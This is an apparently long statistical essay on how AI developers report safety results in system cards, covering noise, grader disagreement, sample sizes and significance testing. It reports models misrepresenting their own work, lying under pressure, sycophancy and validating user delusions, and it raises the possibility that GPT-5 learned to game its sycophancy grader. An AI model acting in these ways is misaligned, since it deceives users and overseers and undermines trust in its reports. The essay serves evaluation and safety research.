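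A safety score moves much less than these figures suggest, because flips in opposite directions largely cancel out. If two runs disagree on a share *D* of *n* prompts, the standard error of the difference between their scores is $\sqrt{D/n}$. Larsen's figures for Llama imply that two runs disagree on roughly 12% of requests at temperature 1 and 2.5% at temperature 0. With 876 requests, the two scores would usually be within about 2.3 points of each other at temperature 1 and about 1 point at temperature 0. On a test with only two labels, the differences would be somewhat smaller.

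Larsen tested small models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on plain requests rather than jailbreaks. Frontier models may switch between passing and failing the same prompt less often, and they almost certainly do on easy requests. If a model fails 1% of the time in each of two runs, its results can differ on at most about 2% of prompts. Results can differ more on jailbreak tests, which developers deliberately fill with borderline cases.

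### When the grader changes its mind

The grader caused some of those flips. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave the same answer with all five seeds to 154 requests, but in nine of those cases the grader gave the identical answers different labels. For Llama this happened with one request out of 643. Larsen had left the grader at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed.

Changing the grader made a bigger difference. When Larsen had Llama 3.1 70B grade the answers from two of the models, it labelled 87.0% as refusals, while Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled 80.4% of the same answers as refusals. Haiku also labelled about 50% more answers as full compliance. A developer that switched graders between two system cards could therefore report a gain of several points without any change in the model.

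Graders can also make the same mistake each time a test is repeated. In another part of the GPT-5.5 card, the pass rate on challenging prompts about hate fell from 94.3% for GPT-5.4 to 86.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translation.

OpenAI was right to check for grading errors, but it mentions no similar check on the categories in which GPT-5.5 improved, such as harassment, where the pass rate rose from 79.0% to 82.2%. A developer that looks for grading errors only when a score falls will remove errors that made the new model look worse and keep those that made it look better.

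### Simulated users and models that change after release

In some tests, a second language model plays the user, which adds another source of variation. OpenAI tests its models this way on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The simulated user responds to what the model has just written, so a small difference in the first reply can lead to a different conversation. On self-harm, the share of acceptable messages fell from 97.7% for GPT-5.4 to 93.7% for GPT-5.5. The simulated users may have pushed harder in one set of conversations, which could explain part of the gap. OpenAI gives neither the number of conversations nor a margin of error. Tests of models that use software tools have a similar problem when another model makes up the tools' replies.

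OpenAI may also update a model after releasing it. Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour rates over the weeks in which each model was in use. For the median category, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next. The categories that changed most did show larger differences between models. Users' requests also change from week to week, and OpenAI updated the models' standing instructions, so the researchers couldn't isolate the cause.

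HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well and how safely a model answers health questions. OpenAI published GPT-5.4's scores on it in March 2026 and again seven weeks later, in the GPT-5.5 card. The scores below don't include the adjustment for answer length that OpenAI introduced in April.

| Model | Score in March | Score in April | Average answer in March | Average answer in April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
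| GPT-5.2 | 63.3 | 60.7 | 2,676 characters | 2,645 characters |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.6 | 55.7 | 3,311 characters | 2,275 characters |
| GPT-5.5 | | 58.4 | | 2,313 characters |

GPT-5.4's score fell 6.9 points between March and April, far more than chance would explain on a test of 5,000 conversations. GPT-5.5 scored 2.7 points better than GPT-5.4 did in April, but 4.2 points worse than GPT-5.4 did in March.

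OpenAI says it had updated its implementation of HealthBench and recalculated the older scores. That may account for much of the drop, but something besides the grading seems to have changed, because GPT-5.4's answers became almost a third shorter while GPT-5.2's stayed about the same length. Either GPT-5.4 had changed since March or OpenAI ran it with different settings. The April scores are the ones to compare, since they all come from the updated implementation.

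### What more answers per prompt can fix

A developer can reduce random variation by collecting several answers to each prompt. For *n* prompts with *K* answers each, the variance of the average score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{nK}.$$

The model fails prompt *i* with probability $q_i$. The between-prompt variance $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance of $q_i$ across prompts. The within-prompt variance $\sigma_W^2$ is the average over prompts of $q_i(1-q_i)$, which measures how unpredictable the model is on prompt *i* and is largest when the model fails that prompt half the time.

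With one answer per prompt, the two terms add up to $p(1-p)/n$, the square of the ordinary standard error for a pass rate. A margin of error based on that standard error therefore already includes the model's randomness. Raising *K*, the number of answers per prompt, shrinks only the second term. How much this helps depends on how the failures are spread across prompts, as in the earlier example of a model that fails 3% of the time on 1,000 prompts.

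| How the failures arise | Standard error, 1 answer | Standard error, 10 answers | Limit with unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model fails every prompt 3% of the time | 0.54 points | 0.17 points | 0 points |
| It fails 60 prompts half the time and the rest never | 0.54 points | 0.39 points | 0.38 points |
| It fails 30 prompts every time and the rest never | 0.54 points | 0.54 points | 0.54 points |

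In the bottom row the extra answers are wasted, and the developer would do better to write more prompts. Extra answers are more useful when a developer compares two models on the same prompts, because pairing removes much of the between-prompt variance and the models' randomness makes up more of what is left.

If a developer repeats a test on exactly the same prompts, only the second term, the within-prompt variance, matters. Suppose a test has 200 borderline prompts, and an unchanged model fails each of them 10% of the time. The variance is then 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. The standard error of a single run is $\sqrt{0.09/200}$, about 2.1 points, and the standard error of the difference between two runs is $\sqrt{2}$ times that, or 3 points. The two scores will be within 1.96 × 3, or about 6 points, of each other about 95% of the time.

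The model might fail 25 prompts in one run and 14 in the next. If these results came from two different models, the developer could announce a 44% reduction in failures. With ten answers per prompt, the usual difference between runs falls to about 1.9 points. Reducing it to one point would take about 35 answers per prompt.

The developer should average those answers, or at least use the same *K* for both models. If the developer counts the prompts that drew any harmful answer, as Anthropic did for Claude 2, the rate rises with *K*, in this example from 10% with one answer to 41% with five. The higher figure is still useful, because real users can try again. Among requests that Larsen's models fulfilled at least once, the median request would need about two attempts.

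Extra answers don't correct an unrepresentative set of prompts or a grader that misreads translations. They also don't average out anything that stays the same throughout a run, such as the version of the model or the software that serves it. To measure that kind of variation, the developer has to repeat the whole test on another day, with both the old model and the new one. OpenAI did part of this when it compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 as a coding agent. It had both models continue from the same points in past work and graded them with the same monitor, so any bias that affected both results would tend to cancel. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than GPT-5.4.

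### One training run

Training also involves chance, such as the order in which a model sees its data, so a developer that trained a model twice by the same method would get two somewhat different models. Even a perfect test of a new model and its predecessor would not remove this variation, because each released model is only one of those its training method could have produced.

This doesn't matter to someone choosing between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, because those are the models on offer, but it matters if the developer credits a new training method. OpenAI says it trained its coding agents to undo their own changes while leaving the user's work alone, and that the share of perfect reversions rose from 18% to 52% with GPT-5.5. A rise that large is unlikely to be luck, although GPT-5.5 differs from GPT-5.4 in other ways that could have contributed.

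Smaller gains are harder to credit to a method. Suppose models trained by the same method had safety scores with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one model from each of two methods, the standard error of the difference would be 2.8 points even if the developer measured both scores exactly. The gap would have to exceed 5.5 points to be significant. The developer could lower that threshold only by training more models with each method, not by adding prompts or answers, and training a frontier model is very expensive.

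## Single figures for sycophancy, honesty and content safety: GPT-5, Grok and Gemini

So far, checking whether a claimed improvement could be due to chance has required a margin of error, the number of prompts or a second run of the test. Developers often publish none of these and give only one figure for each model or the change between them, but that is sometimes still enough to rule out chance.

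In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, a family of models and a router that picks between them. The fast model, gpt-5-main, succeeded GPT-4o, and the slower gpt-5-thinking succeeded o3. That spring, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it was sycophantic. To train GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. It then reported these results.

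| Measurement | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline score (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
| Sycophancy in live traffic, free users | Rate not given | 69% lower | Not reported |
| Sycophancy in live traffic, paid users | Rate not given | 75% lower | Not reported |

The offline score comes from OpenAI's fixed set of test messages. The live figures come from early A/B tests, in which some users get the old model and others the new one, and from a random sample of the answers. OpenAI calls them preliminary. It gives no number of conversations and no interval for either measurement. (The sentence that announces the offline result also lists the two scores in the wrong order, so that GPT-5 seems to be the more sycophantic model. The table has them the right way round.)

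OpenAI tested other differences in the same card for significance. On requests for disallowed content, it found gpt-5-main significantly better than GPT-4o in two categories of illicit advice and significantly worse on threatening hate and sexual exploitation. It attributed three other declines to "natural noise". It didn't say whether the sycophancy differences were significant or noise. It also gave no sycophancy score for o3, the model gpt-5-thinking replaced, so readers can't tell whether the newer model is less sycophantic.

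### How many conversations a drop needs

If the offline score is a simple failure rate, 14.5% of GPT-4o's answers and 5.2% of gpt-5-main's were sycophantic. How many conversations would OpenAI have needed to detect a drop of that size?

For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true gap between two models must be about 2.8 standard errors. It needs 1.96 to reach the threshold, and another 0.84 because the observed gap will often come out smaller than the true one. Setting the gap $p_1 - p_2$ equal to 2.8 standard errors of the difference and solving for the number of conversations per model gives

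$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

| Change in failure rate | Gap | Conversations needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 14.5% to 5.2% (GPT-4o to gpt-5-main) | 9.3 points | about 160 |
| 5.2% to 4.0% (gpt-5-main to gpt-5-thinking) | 1.2 points | about 4,800 |
| 5% to 4% | 1 point | about 6,700 |

Because the sample-size formula squares the gap, a test needs roughly four times as many conversations to detect a gap half as wide. Detecting a drop from 14.5% to 5.2% takes only about 160 conversations, and it would be surprising if a company of OpenAI's size had used fewer. Even if many of the messages were near-copies of one another and this tripled the requirement, the test would need fewer than 500.

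If each score is a number of failures divided by the same number of conversations, the smallest test that produces all three scores after rounding has 173 conversations, with 25 failures for GPT-4o, 9 for gpt-5-main and 7 for gpt-5-thinking. At that size, the drop from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main is statistically significant even in the least favourable case, where the two models never failed on the same conversation (p = 0.009). The further drop from 9 failures to 7 for gpt-5-thinking is well within chance. OpenAI may have used a far larger test, but nothing it published shows whether it did.

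OpenAI doesn't say that the score is a failure rate, so it could be an average of grades, with 0.3 for mild flattery and 1 for the worst. The clue about 173 conversations would then be useless. The estimate of 160 would be, if anything, too high, because the variance of grades between 0 and 1 with a given average is largest when every grade is either 0 or 1.

GPT-5's training is a bigger concern than the sample. OpenAI rewarded the model for low sycophancy scores, and if a similar grader produced the offline results, the model may partly have learned to avoid what that grader detects. Testing more conversations would not reveal this, but an outside test might. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots over long conversations, found that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o in the chat interface and reinforced delusions less, but it also found substantial levels of bad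 behaviour in the updated models.

### Live traffic and the missing base rate

The A/B tests avoid a problem that affected OpenAI's later resampling method, because both models ran in the live product at the same time and changes in the product or its users would affect both. The live figures don't include a base rate for how often GPT-4o was sycophantic to begin with. OpenAI ran live A/B tests again for GPT-5.1.

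| If GPT-4o's rate was | A 69% fall brings it to | Sycophantic answers avoided per 10,000 | Answers needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1% | 690 | about 200 |
| 1% | 0.31% | 69 | about 2,100 |
| 0.1% | 0.031% | 7 | about 21,600 |

The last column uses the same formula, again for an 80% chance of detection. In every row, GPT-4o would give about 20 sycophantic answers in the sample, because when failures are rare, the evidence for a relative change depends almost entirely on the number of failures, not the number of answers. To detect a fall in the failure rate by a fraction *r*, the old model must fail about $7.85(2-r)/r^2$ times. This is about 22 failures for a fall of 69%, 47 for 50%, 350 for 20% and 1,500 for 10%.

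ChatGPT has so many users that OpenAI could easily have collected 22 sycophantic answers from GPT-4o. The falls in live use are also close to the offline fall, which works out at 64%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the overall improvement, though this is only an argument from plausibility. It is harder to judge how much the improvement matters to users, because it could mean seven fewer sycophantic answers in every 10,000 or nearly 700 fewer. The figures also don't show whether paid users now get fewer sycophantic answers than free users, because each percentage is relative to that group's own starting rate, and the two rates could differ.

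### Three times fewer failures, described as "on par"

OpenAI's jailbreak results in the same card show how much a reader's impression depends on whether a change is reported in relative or absolute terms. The table gives the share of attacks that got an unsafe answer.

| Subject of the attack | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Relative change | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 1.5% | 0.5% | −67% | −1.0 points |
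| Violence | 0.8% | 0.1% | −88% | −0.7 points |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.5% | 0.1% | −80% | −0.4 points |
| Sexual content | 0.9% | 0.5% | −44% | −0.4 points |

OpenAI describes gpt-5-thinking as generally "on par" with o3 on jailbreaks, but describes the offline sycophancy result as "nearly 3x better". Three of the four jailbreak rates fell by more than the sycophancy rate in relative terms, but the sycophancy fall is more than nine times as large as any of them in percentage points. Both descriptions are defensible. OpenAI deserves credit for describing the jailbreak results modestly, because detecting the fall from 1.5% to 0.5% would take about 1,550 attacks per model.

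A relative figure also depends on what the developer counts. On prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found that gpt-5-main made 26% fewer errors per factual claim than GPT-4o and gave 44% fewer answers with at least one major error. Only the first figure includes minor errors, and the second also depends on answer length, because a longer answer has more chances to contain an error.

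Grading errors distort relative changes too. OpenAI's grader agreed with human raters on 75% of factual claims, and when OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader had often caught a real error the raters missed. But if a grader wrongly flagged 2% of good answers, a true fall from 10% to 3% would appear as a fall from 11.8% to 4.9%. The relative reduction would shrink from 70% to 58%, while the absolute gap would hardly change, from 7 points to 6.9. This is because equal false alarms mostly cancel out when one rate is subtracted from the other, as with GPT-5.5.

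OpenAI gives full rates for honesty in the sense of a model not misrepresenting its own work. It claims "significantly less deceptive behavior" for gpt-5-thinking than for o3 on four tests. The rate of deceptive answers fell from 47% to 17% on coding tasks that the model could not complete, from 61% to 11% with broken browsing tools, and from 87% to 9% on questions about images that OpenAI had removed. About 35 tasks per model would be enough to detect the smallest of these three falls. The fourth test, AbstentionBench, has questions that can't be answered properly. The share on which the model rightly held back rose from 44% to 53%, a change that would take about 480 questions to detect.

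Chance is unlikely to explain these gaps, except perhaps the last. But OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on impossible coding tasks, tasks with deliberately disabled tools, and questions with missing images, and had rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do them. Three of the four tests closely resemble this training, and they show the largest gains. The gain on AbstentionBench may be a better guide to how honest the model is in situations its training didn't cover.

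### Grok 4.20: one kind of sycophancy falls and another doesn't

xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, also publishes single rates. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers a model that can work alone or as several agents together. The figures below are for the model working alone. The last column is the number of prompts per model that would give an 80% chance of detecting the change from Grok 4 to Grok 4.20.

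| Measure (lower is better) | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies under pressure | 43% | Not in the card | 27% | about 140 |
| Changes its answer after a misleading hint | 7% | Not in the card | 4% | about 900 |
| Answers differently depending on the user's belief | 36% | Not in the card | 35% | about 36,000 |
| Validates a user's delusion | 4% | 8% | 2% | about 1,100 |

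xAI gives neither the number of prompts nor an interval for any of these. It does describe one test as having several thousand prompts, a test of refusals, but there it reports no scores for older models.

The first row comes from a modified version of MASK, a public set of questions. The test compares a model's answer in a scenario that gives it a reason to lie with what it says it believes when asked separately. xAI says Grok 4.20 is "significantly more honest" than Grok 4. Detecting a fall of 16 points takes only about 140 questions, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

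It is less clear whether the fall means that the model is more honest. xAI calculates the honesty score as one minus the rate of lies, and it counts an answer as a lie only if the model has consistent beliefs and explicitly contradicts them. A model therefore counts as honest if it dodges the question or has no stable belief about it. xAI suggests that the gain may come from better instruction-following. It gives the same explanation for a worse result elsewhere in the card. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4 cooperated in 16% of cases, Grok 4.1 in 20% and Grok 4.20 in 32%.

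The two middle rows measure different kinds of sycophancy. In a test that Anthropic developed, the user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer, for example that the missing element in sodium bicarbonate is nitrogen. The share of answers that change because of the suggestion fell from 7% to 4%, and to 3% with several agents. xAI rounds to whole percentages, so the true drop from 7% to 4% could be anywhere from two to four points. The test would need about 2,000 prompts to detect a two-point drop, or about 500 to detect a four-point drop.

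For its own test, xAI takes a real conversation, such as one about UFO sightings, and makes two versions in which the user holds opposite beliefs. It then counts the pairs that get substantially different answers. The rate went from 36% to 35%, and was 38% with several agents. xAI fairly describes these rates as roughly similar. But answers vary from run to run, so some of the 36% may have nothing to do with the user's belief. xAI mentions no control in which both versions are identical. Without one, a constant amount of random variation could hide a real improvement.

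The delusion figures come from an automated audit, in which a tool builds detailed scenarios from handwritten outlines. The rate doubled from Grok 4 to Grok 4.1, then fell by three quarters in Grok 4.20. xAI says Grok 4.20 corrects delusions more often than previous versions did. It would take about 200 scenarios to detect the change from Grok 4.1 and about 1,100 to detect the change from Grok 4. If the scenarios came from a small number of outlines, more would be needed.

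Grok 4.1 also cooperated with misuse in chat more often than Grok 4 (33% against 19%), and the rate then fell to 14% with Grok 4.20. The size of an improvement therefore depends on which older model a developer picks for comparison. On lying and the other two forms of sycophancy, xAI compares Grok 4.20 only with Grok 4, leaving out Grok 4.1.

### Gemini and the percentage change

Google's recent model cards for Gemini report content safety as a percentage change from the previous model, which gives readers less information than xAI's rates. For example, if a developer reports 10% fewer policy violations on a test of 5,000 prompts, readers can't tell how many violations either model had.

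| Violations, old model | Violations, new model | Rates | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 20% and 18% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 90 | 2% and 1.8% | 0.46 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.2% and 0.18% | 0.82 |

All three rows would appear as "−10%". The improvement is statistically significant in the top row, but in the bottom row it consists of a single answer. Similarly, a regression of "+10%" could mean one extra violation or a hundred, and no statistical method can tell which from the percentage alone.

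Two more numbers would fix this. When violations are rare, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio between two models' violations is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{F_{\text{old}}} + \frac{1}{F_{\text{new}}}},$$

where $F$ is each model's number of violations on tests of equal size. For 100 and 90 violations it is 0.145, which gives a 95% interval from about 32% fewer violations to about 20% more. A developer that doesn't want to reveal its prompts, or even how many it has, could still print the two counts.

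A percentage change can also be ambiguous. If a model breaks policy on 12% of prompts, a reduction of "10%" could bring the rate down to 10.8%, or to 2% if the developer means percentage points. The percentage could also refer to either violations or safe answers. If 98% of a model's answers are safe, a 1% relative improvement raises that share to 98.98%, which nearly halves its violations.

A reader also cannot reconstruct the history of a violation rate by chaining the changes from card to card. Three successive regressions of 5% would leave a model with about 16% more violations than the one that started the series, but the rate might have gone from 0.1% to 0.12% or from 10% to 11.6%. The 16% figure also assumes that the test stayed the same, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests sometimes changed.

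### Do newer models flatter less?

Independent studies compare many more models than a system card does, but they don't all measure the same thing. Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested in SycEval, which tests whether a model changes its answer when a user disputes it, but the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT, which tests for social sycophancy, such as excessive validation of the user. In one measure of social sycophancy, the model is given each side of a personal conflict separately and counts as sycophantic if it tells both parties that they are not in the wrong.

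*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), from Stanford University, is the broadest comparison over time. Queen and Zou repeated the set-ups of 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line against release date and estimated how much of the original effect remained in September 2026. They counted a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the effect was left. Twenty-two findings had expired, 17 had weakened, eight persisted and three had grown stronger.

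Six of the 11 findings about sycophancy and deception no longer held. For instance, newer models mostly no longer abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. But one of the three effects that grew was a form of sycophancy, the tendency to match praise to the user's preference.

Some press coverage reported this as a general rise in sycophancy. A Russian article by Губайловский, published on 24 November, was headlined *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more"). The result is narrower, and it fits the Grok figures rather well. Grok 4.20 was less likely to accept a wrong fact from a user, but its answers depended on the user's beliefs about as much as before. Developers may have had more success reducing sycophancy about facts, where a grader can check the right answer, than sycophancy about opinions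 and taste. Two sets of results are only weak evidence for this, though.

Queen and Zou's measure is itself relative, so an effect that has shrunk to a fifth of its original size counts as expired whether it fell from 50 points to 10 or from 5 points to a barely noticeable 1. A trend across eight developers doesn't show that any particular model is less sycophantic than its predecessor, and an effect can expire overall while remaining strong in some models. Findings probably become widely cited partly because the effect was striking in the models of the time, so some fading is to be expected.

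UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* notes that the analysis was a blog post without peer review. Turner (2026) argues in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* that the results would probably have been out of date after months of peer review.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the economists Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear trend towards more sycophancy. They wrote two opening messages for each of 30 decisions, such as how to invest or how much to give away, with the user leaning opposite ways in the two messages. They sent all 60 messages to 54 models from eight companies and measured how far the replies favoured the user's leaning. Sixty messages are too few to separate most neighbouring versions, but 54 models can reveal a strong trend. The study could still have missed a weak trend in either direction.

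All such comparisons are observational. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) warns that newer models also differ from older ones in size, price tier and training, so a trend doesn't reveal its cause. Providers also change models without notice, and researchers can test an old model only as it is served today. The audit *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested the same API endpoint (the connection through which software uses a model) twice within two months and found that the model's behaviour had reversed completely.

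Most researchers test models through such connections, while most of the public uses an app or website. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the two, on the reasoning that companies often tune their consumer products for warmth and rapport. A developer's offline score could therefore be accurate for the model but not for the product. This makes OpenAI's live measurement for GPT-5 valuable even though it lacks a base rate.

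Even an accurate sycophancy score is only a rough guide to harm. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people make decisions, some of them after a conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning. Yet the conversations moved people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, apparently because the chatbot also supplied useful information. When the researchers instructed it to be more sycophantic, this effect shrank, but people still didn't end up further apart than those who had no conversation. The experiment covered choices on topics such as money and public policy, and a user with a delusion might respond very differently.

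## When the card mentions statistical confidence: GPT-5.1, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-6.2

OpenAI gave no margin of error for GPT-5's live sycophancy results, but when it ran live A/B tests of GPT-5.1 three months later, it said how confident it was in each result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) covers a fast model and one that reasons for longer. The tests compared how often each model and its immediate predecessor gave undesired responses in three sensitive situations: signs of delusion, psychosis or mania (which OpenAI calls mental health), unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT (emotional reliance), and self-harm or suicide.

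| Situation | Model | Change in live use | Statistical confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | Instant | Slight improvement | Low |
| Mental health | Thinking | Slight improvement | Low |
| Emotional reliance | Instant | Regression | Low |
| Emotional reliance | Thinking | Improvement | High |
| Self-harm and suicide | Instant | Neutral | Low |
| Self-harm and suicide | Thinking | Improvement | Low |

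Four of the six comparisons showed improvements, but OpenAI labelled three of those four as low confidence. It gave the one regression the same label, so it treated good and bad results alike. It doesn't publish counts or p-values, or define the cutoff between "low" and "high" confidence.

The only high-confidence result conflicts with OpenAI's offline test of emotional reliance, on which GPT-5.1 Thinking's score fell from 81.2% to 78.5%. Both results could be right, because the offline conversations are typically very long and already contain bad answers from older models, so the test mostly measures how a model behaves after a conversation has gone wrong. OpenAI gave no confidence labels for the offline changes, even the larger ones, such as a fall from 81.5% to 74.7% on harassment.

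### Why a large live test can have wide error bars

OpenAI says the error bars on its live results are wide because undesired responses are extremely rare and the A/B tests were relatively small. In an invented example, 50,000 conversations with the old model contain 10 bad answers and 50,000 with the new one contain five. The observed rate has halved, but the 95% interval runs from 83% fewer bad answers to 46% more, and the p-value is 0.30. The interval is this wide because only 15 of the 100,000 conversations contained a bad answer. At that base rate, OpenAI would need about 235,000 conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real halving.

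If both models had given seven bad answers, the result would be neutral, like GPT-5.1 Instant's on self-harm, but the interval would run from 65% fewer bad answers to 185% more, or almost three times as many. OpenAI was therefore right to label its neutral result "low confidence" too, and to keep measuring after launch, when many more conversations become available.

### Significance for the declines only

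OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026) compared the new model with GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.1 Instant on difficult conversations. OpenAI acknowledged regressions on sexual content and self-harm. It said that two other regressions, on graphic violence and violent illicit behaviour, "have low statistical significance". It described the remaining categories as on par or improved, without mentioning significance.

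Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gave new scores for the same older models. The table shows how GPT-5.3 Instant compared with GPT-5.2 Instant in each card.

| Category | OpenAI's comment in March | Scores in March | Scores in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | Regression, low significance | 85.2% to 78.1% | 76.6% to 86.7% |
| Violent illicit behaviour | Regression, low significance | 96.5% to 92.6% | 95.9% to 92.5% |
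| Sexual content | Regression | 92.6% to 86.6% | 94.0% to 85.7% |
| Self-harm | Regression | 92.3% to 89.5% | 93.6% to 88.4% |
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | On par or improved | 83.2% to 92.1% | 94.7% to 92.7% |
| Hate | On par or improved | 85.1% to 86.8% | 85.2% to 90.4% |
| Extremism | On par or improved | 97.9% to 98.1% | 98.1% to 100% |

The 7.1-point fall on graphic violence became a 10.1-point rise in May, so OpenAI had good reason to doubt the fall. (By then OpenAI called the category "gore", but said that only the name had changed.) The other doubtful regression, on violent illicit behaviour, appeared again at almost the same size.

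The biggest gain in March, 8.9 points on non-violent illicit behaviour, became a loss of two points in May. Chance is probably not the main reason, because GPT-5.1 Instant's score in that category rose from 65.6% to 90.7% between the two cards, which suggests that OpenAI had changed the prompts or the grading. OpenAI also merged the hate and harassment categories in May, and the older models may have changed between the cards. Still, the March card included a warning about only one of the two large changes that later reversed.

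OpenAI's phrase "on par or improved" also leaves out a decline on hate. GPT-5.3 Instant scored slightly higher than GPT-5.2 Instant in March, but 9.1 points lower than GPT-5.1 Instant, which had scored 95.9%.

OpenAI did the same in September with GPT-6 Astra's image tests, where it mentioned significance only for the decline on hate.

Testing only the declines for significance can make a new model look safer than its predecessor when it isn't, even if every statement about significance is correct. Suppose two models are equally safe on 20 measures. By chance, about ten scores will rise and ten will fall. A developer that tests only the falls will usually find that few or none are significant, and can then report ten improvements and hardly any regressions.

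Developers have a good reason to check regressions first. A real decline may require more training, an extra safeguard or a delayed release, and it would be wasteful to do any of this because of noise, whereas a real gain requires no action. But this doesn't justify publishing gains without the same check, because once a developer has both models' results, testing a gain takes no more work than testing a loss.

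The reply also counts against the usual threshold of p < 0.05, which protects the developer from false alarms but makes real regressions easier to miss. If a model's true pass rate fell from 85% to 80%, a comparison with 200 independent prompts per model would find a significant difference only about 26% of the time. The rest of the time, the developer could truthfully say that the regression was not significant. A developer who wants to catch regressions should worry at least as much about these misses as about false alarms.

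### When "comparable" means "not significant"

A non-significant decline can still be real, and the true decline can be much larger than the observed one. The 95% interval for a non-significant difference includes zero and extends about equally far on either side of the observed value. If GPT-5.3 Instant's fall of 7.1 points on graphic violence was not significant, the interval must also include a fall of about 14 points. When a developer dismisses a larger decline as non-significant, the interval must be wider, so the test has ruled out less.

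In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI improved its method by using an exact McNemar test, a paired test that counts only the prompts on which the two models' results differed. It marked significant changes from GPT-5.3 Instant in either direction with an asterisk. Only two of the eight categories changed significantly, and both got worse. The score fell from 86.7% to 70.3% on gore and from 85.7% to 80.6% on sexual content. OpenAI called the models "comparable (i.e., not statistically significantly different)" in the other six categories, including hate, where the score fell from 90.4% to 82.7%, a larger drop than on sexual content.

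OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, but the missing asterisk on extremism limits how many that test could have had. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 100% and GPT-5.5 Instant 94.3%, so the older model passed every prompt the new one failed. Six such failures would have been a significant difference (p = 0.03), but five would not (p = 0.06). If each model answered each prompt once, GPT-5.5 Instant failed at most five, which means the test had at most 88 prompts. A set of 53, with three failures for GPT-5.5 Instant, would reproduce the printed scores of all four models in the table. With 53 prompts, a new model could fail five (9%) when its predecessor failed none, and OpenAI would still call the two comparable.

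OpenAI didn't apply the two-way test throughout the card. For the image tests and emotional reliance, it again mentioned significance only to discount declines.

### How to test for no change

If a developer reads "not significant" as "no change", a smaller test is less likely to find a difference that it has to explain. In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is instead that the models differ by at least some margin, so the developer has to show that the difference is smaller.

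The margin, Δ, is the largest difference that the developer considers unimportant. The developer has to choose it before seeing the results, or it could simply pick one wide enough to pass. The usual method is two one-sided tests, often called TOST. If *d* is the new model's score minus the old one's and *SE* is the standard error of that difference, the models count as equivalent when both of these hold:

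$$\frac{d+\Delta}{SE} > 1.645 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\Delta-d}{SE} > 1.645.$$

Passing the left-hand test shows that the new model is not worse by Δ or more, and passing the right-hand test shows that it is not better by Δ or more. Each test has a 5% risk of a false pass. Using both is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. A developer that cares only about regressions can use the left-hand test alone, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test.

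In OpenAI's jailbreak test, GPT-5.1 Thinking resisted 96.7% of attacks and GPT-5 Thinking resisted 97.4%. OpenAI called the new model "on par with its predecessor" but did not report how many attacks it used. The table shows what the same scores would mean for three possible numbers of attacks, assuming a margin of two points and independent attacks.

| Attacks per model | p-value for a difference | 90% interval for the change | Significantly different? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
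|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 | −2.5 to +1.1 points | No | No |
| 2,000 | 0.19 | −1.6 to +0.2 points | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | −1.1 to −0.3 points | Yes | Yes |

With 500 attacks, the developer has found no difference but hasn't shown that the models are equivalent. With 2,000, it can claim equivalence. With 10,000, it knows that the new model is slightly worse and that the decline is smaller than the margin. Given these scores, the developer would need about 920 attacks per model to claim that the two are "on par".

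*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a real result like the one in the third row, which may look contradictory. Gringras tested whether scaffolds, the software that developers build around a model to make it plan, use tools or check its work, change its scores on safety tests. He ran six models on four sets of questions, with and without three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 answers. Before collecting the data, he registered a margin of two percentage points.

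With ReAct, a scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, the share of safe answers fell by 0.8 points. The drop was statistically significant even after Gringras corrected for testing three scaffolds (p = 0.017). But its 90% interval, −1.19 to −0.30, was well inside the margin, so the results with and without ReAct were also equivalent. Another scaffold, which splits a question into parts, lowered the share by 7.3 points, a drop that was significant and far outside the margin.

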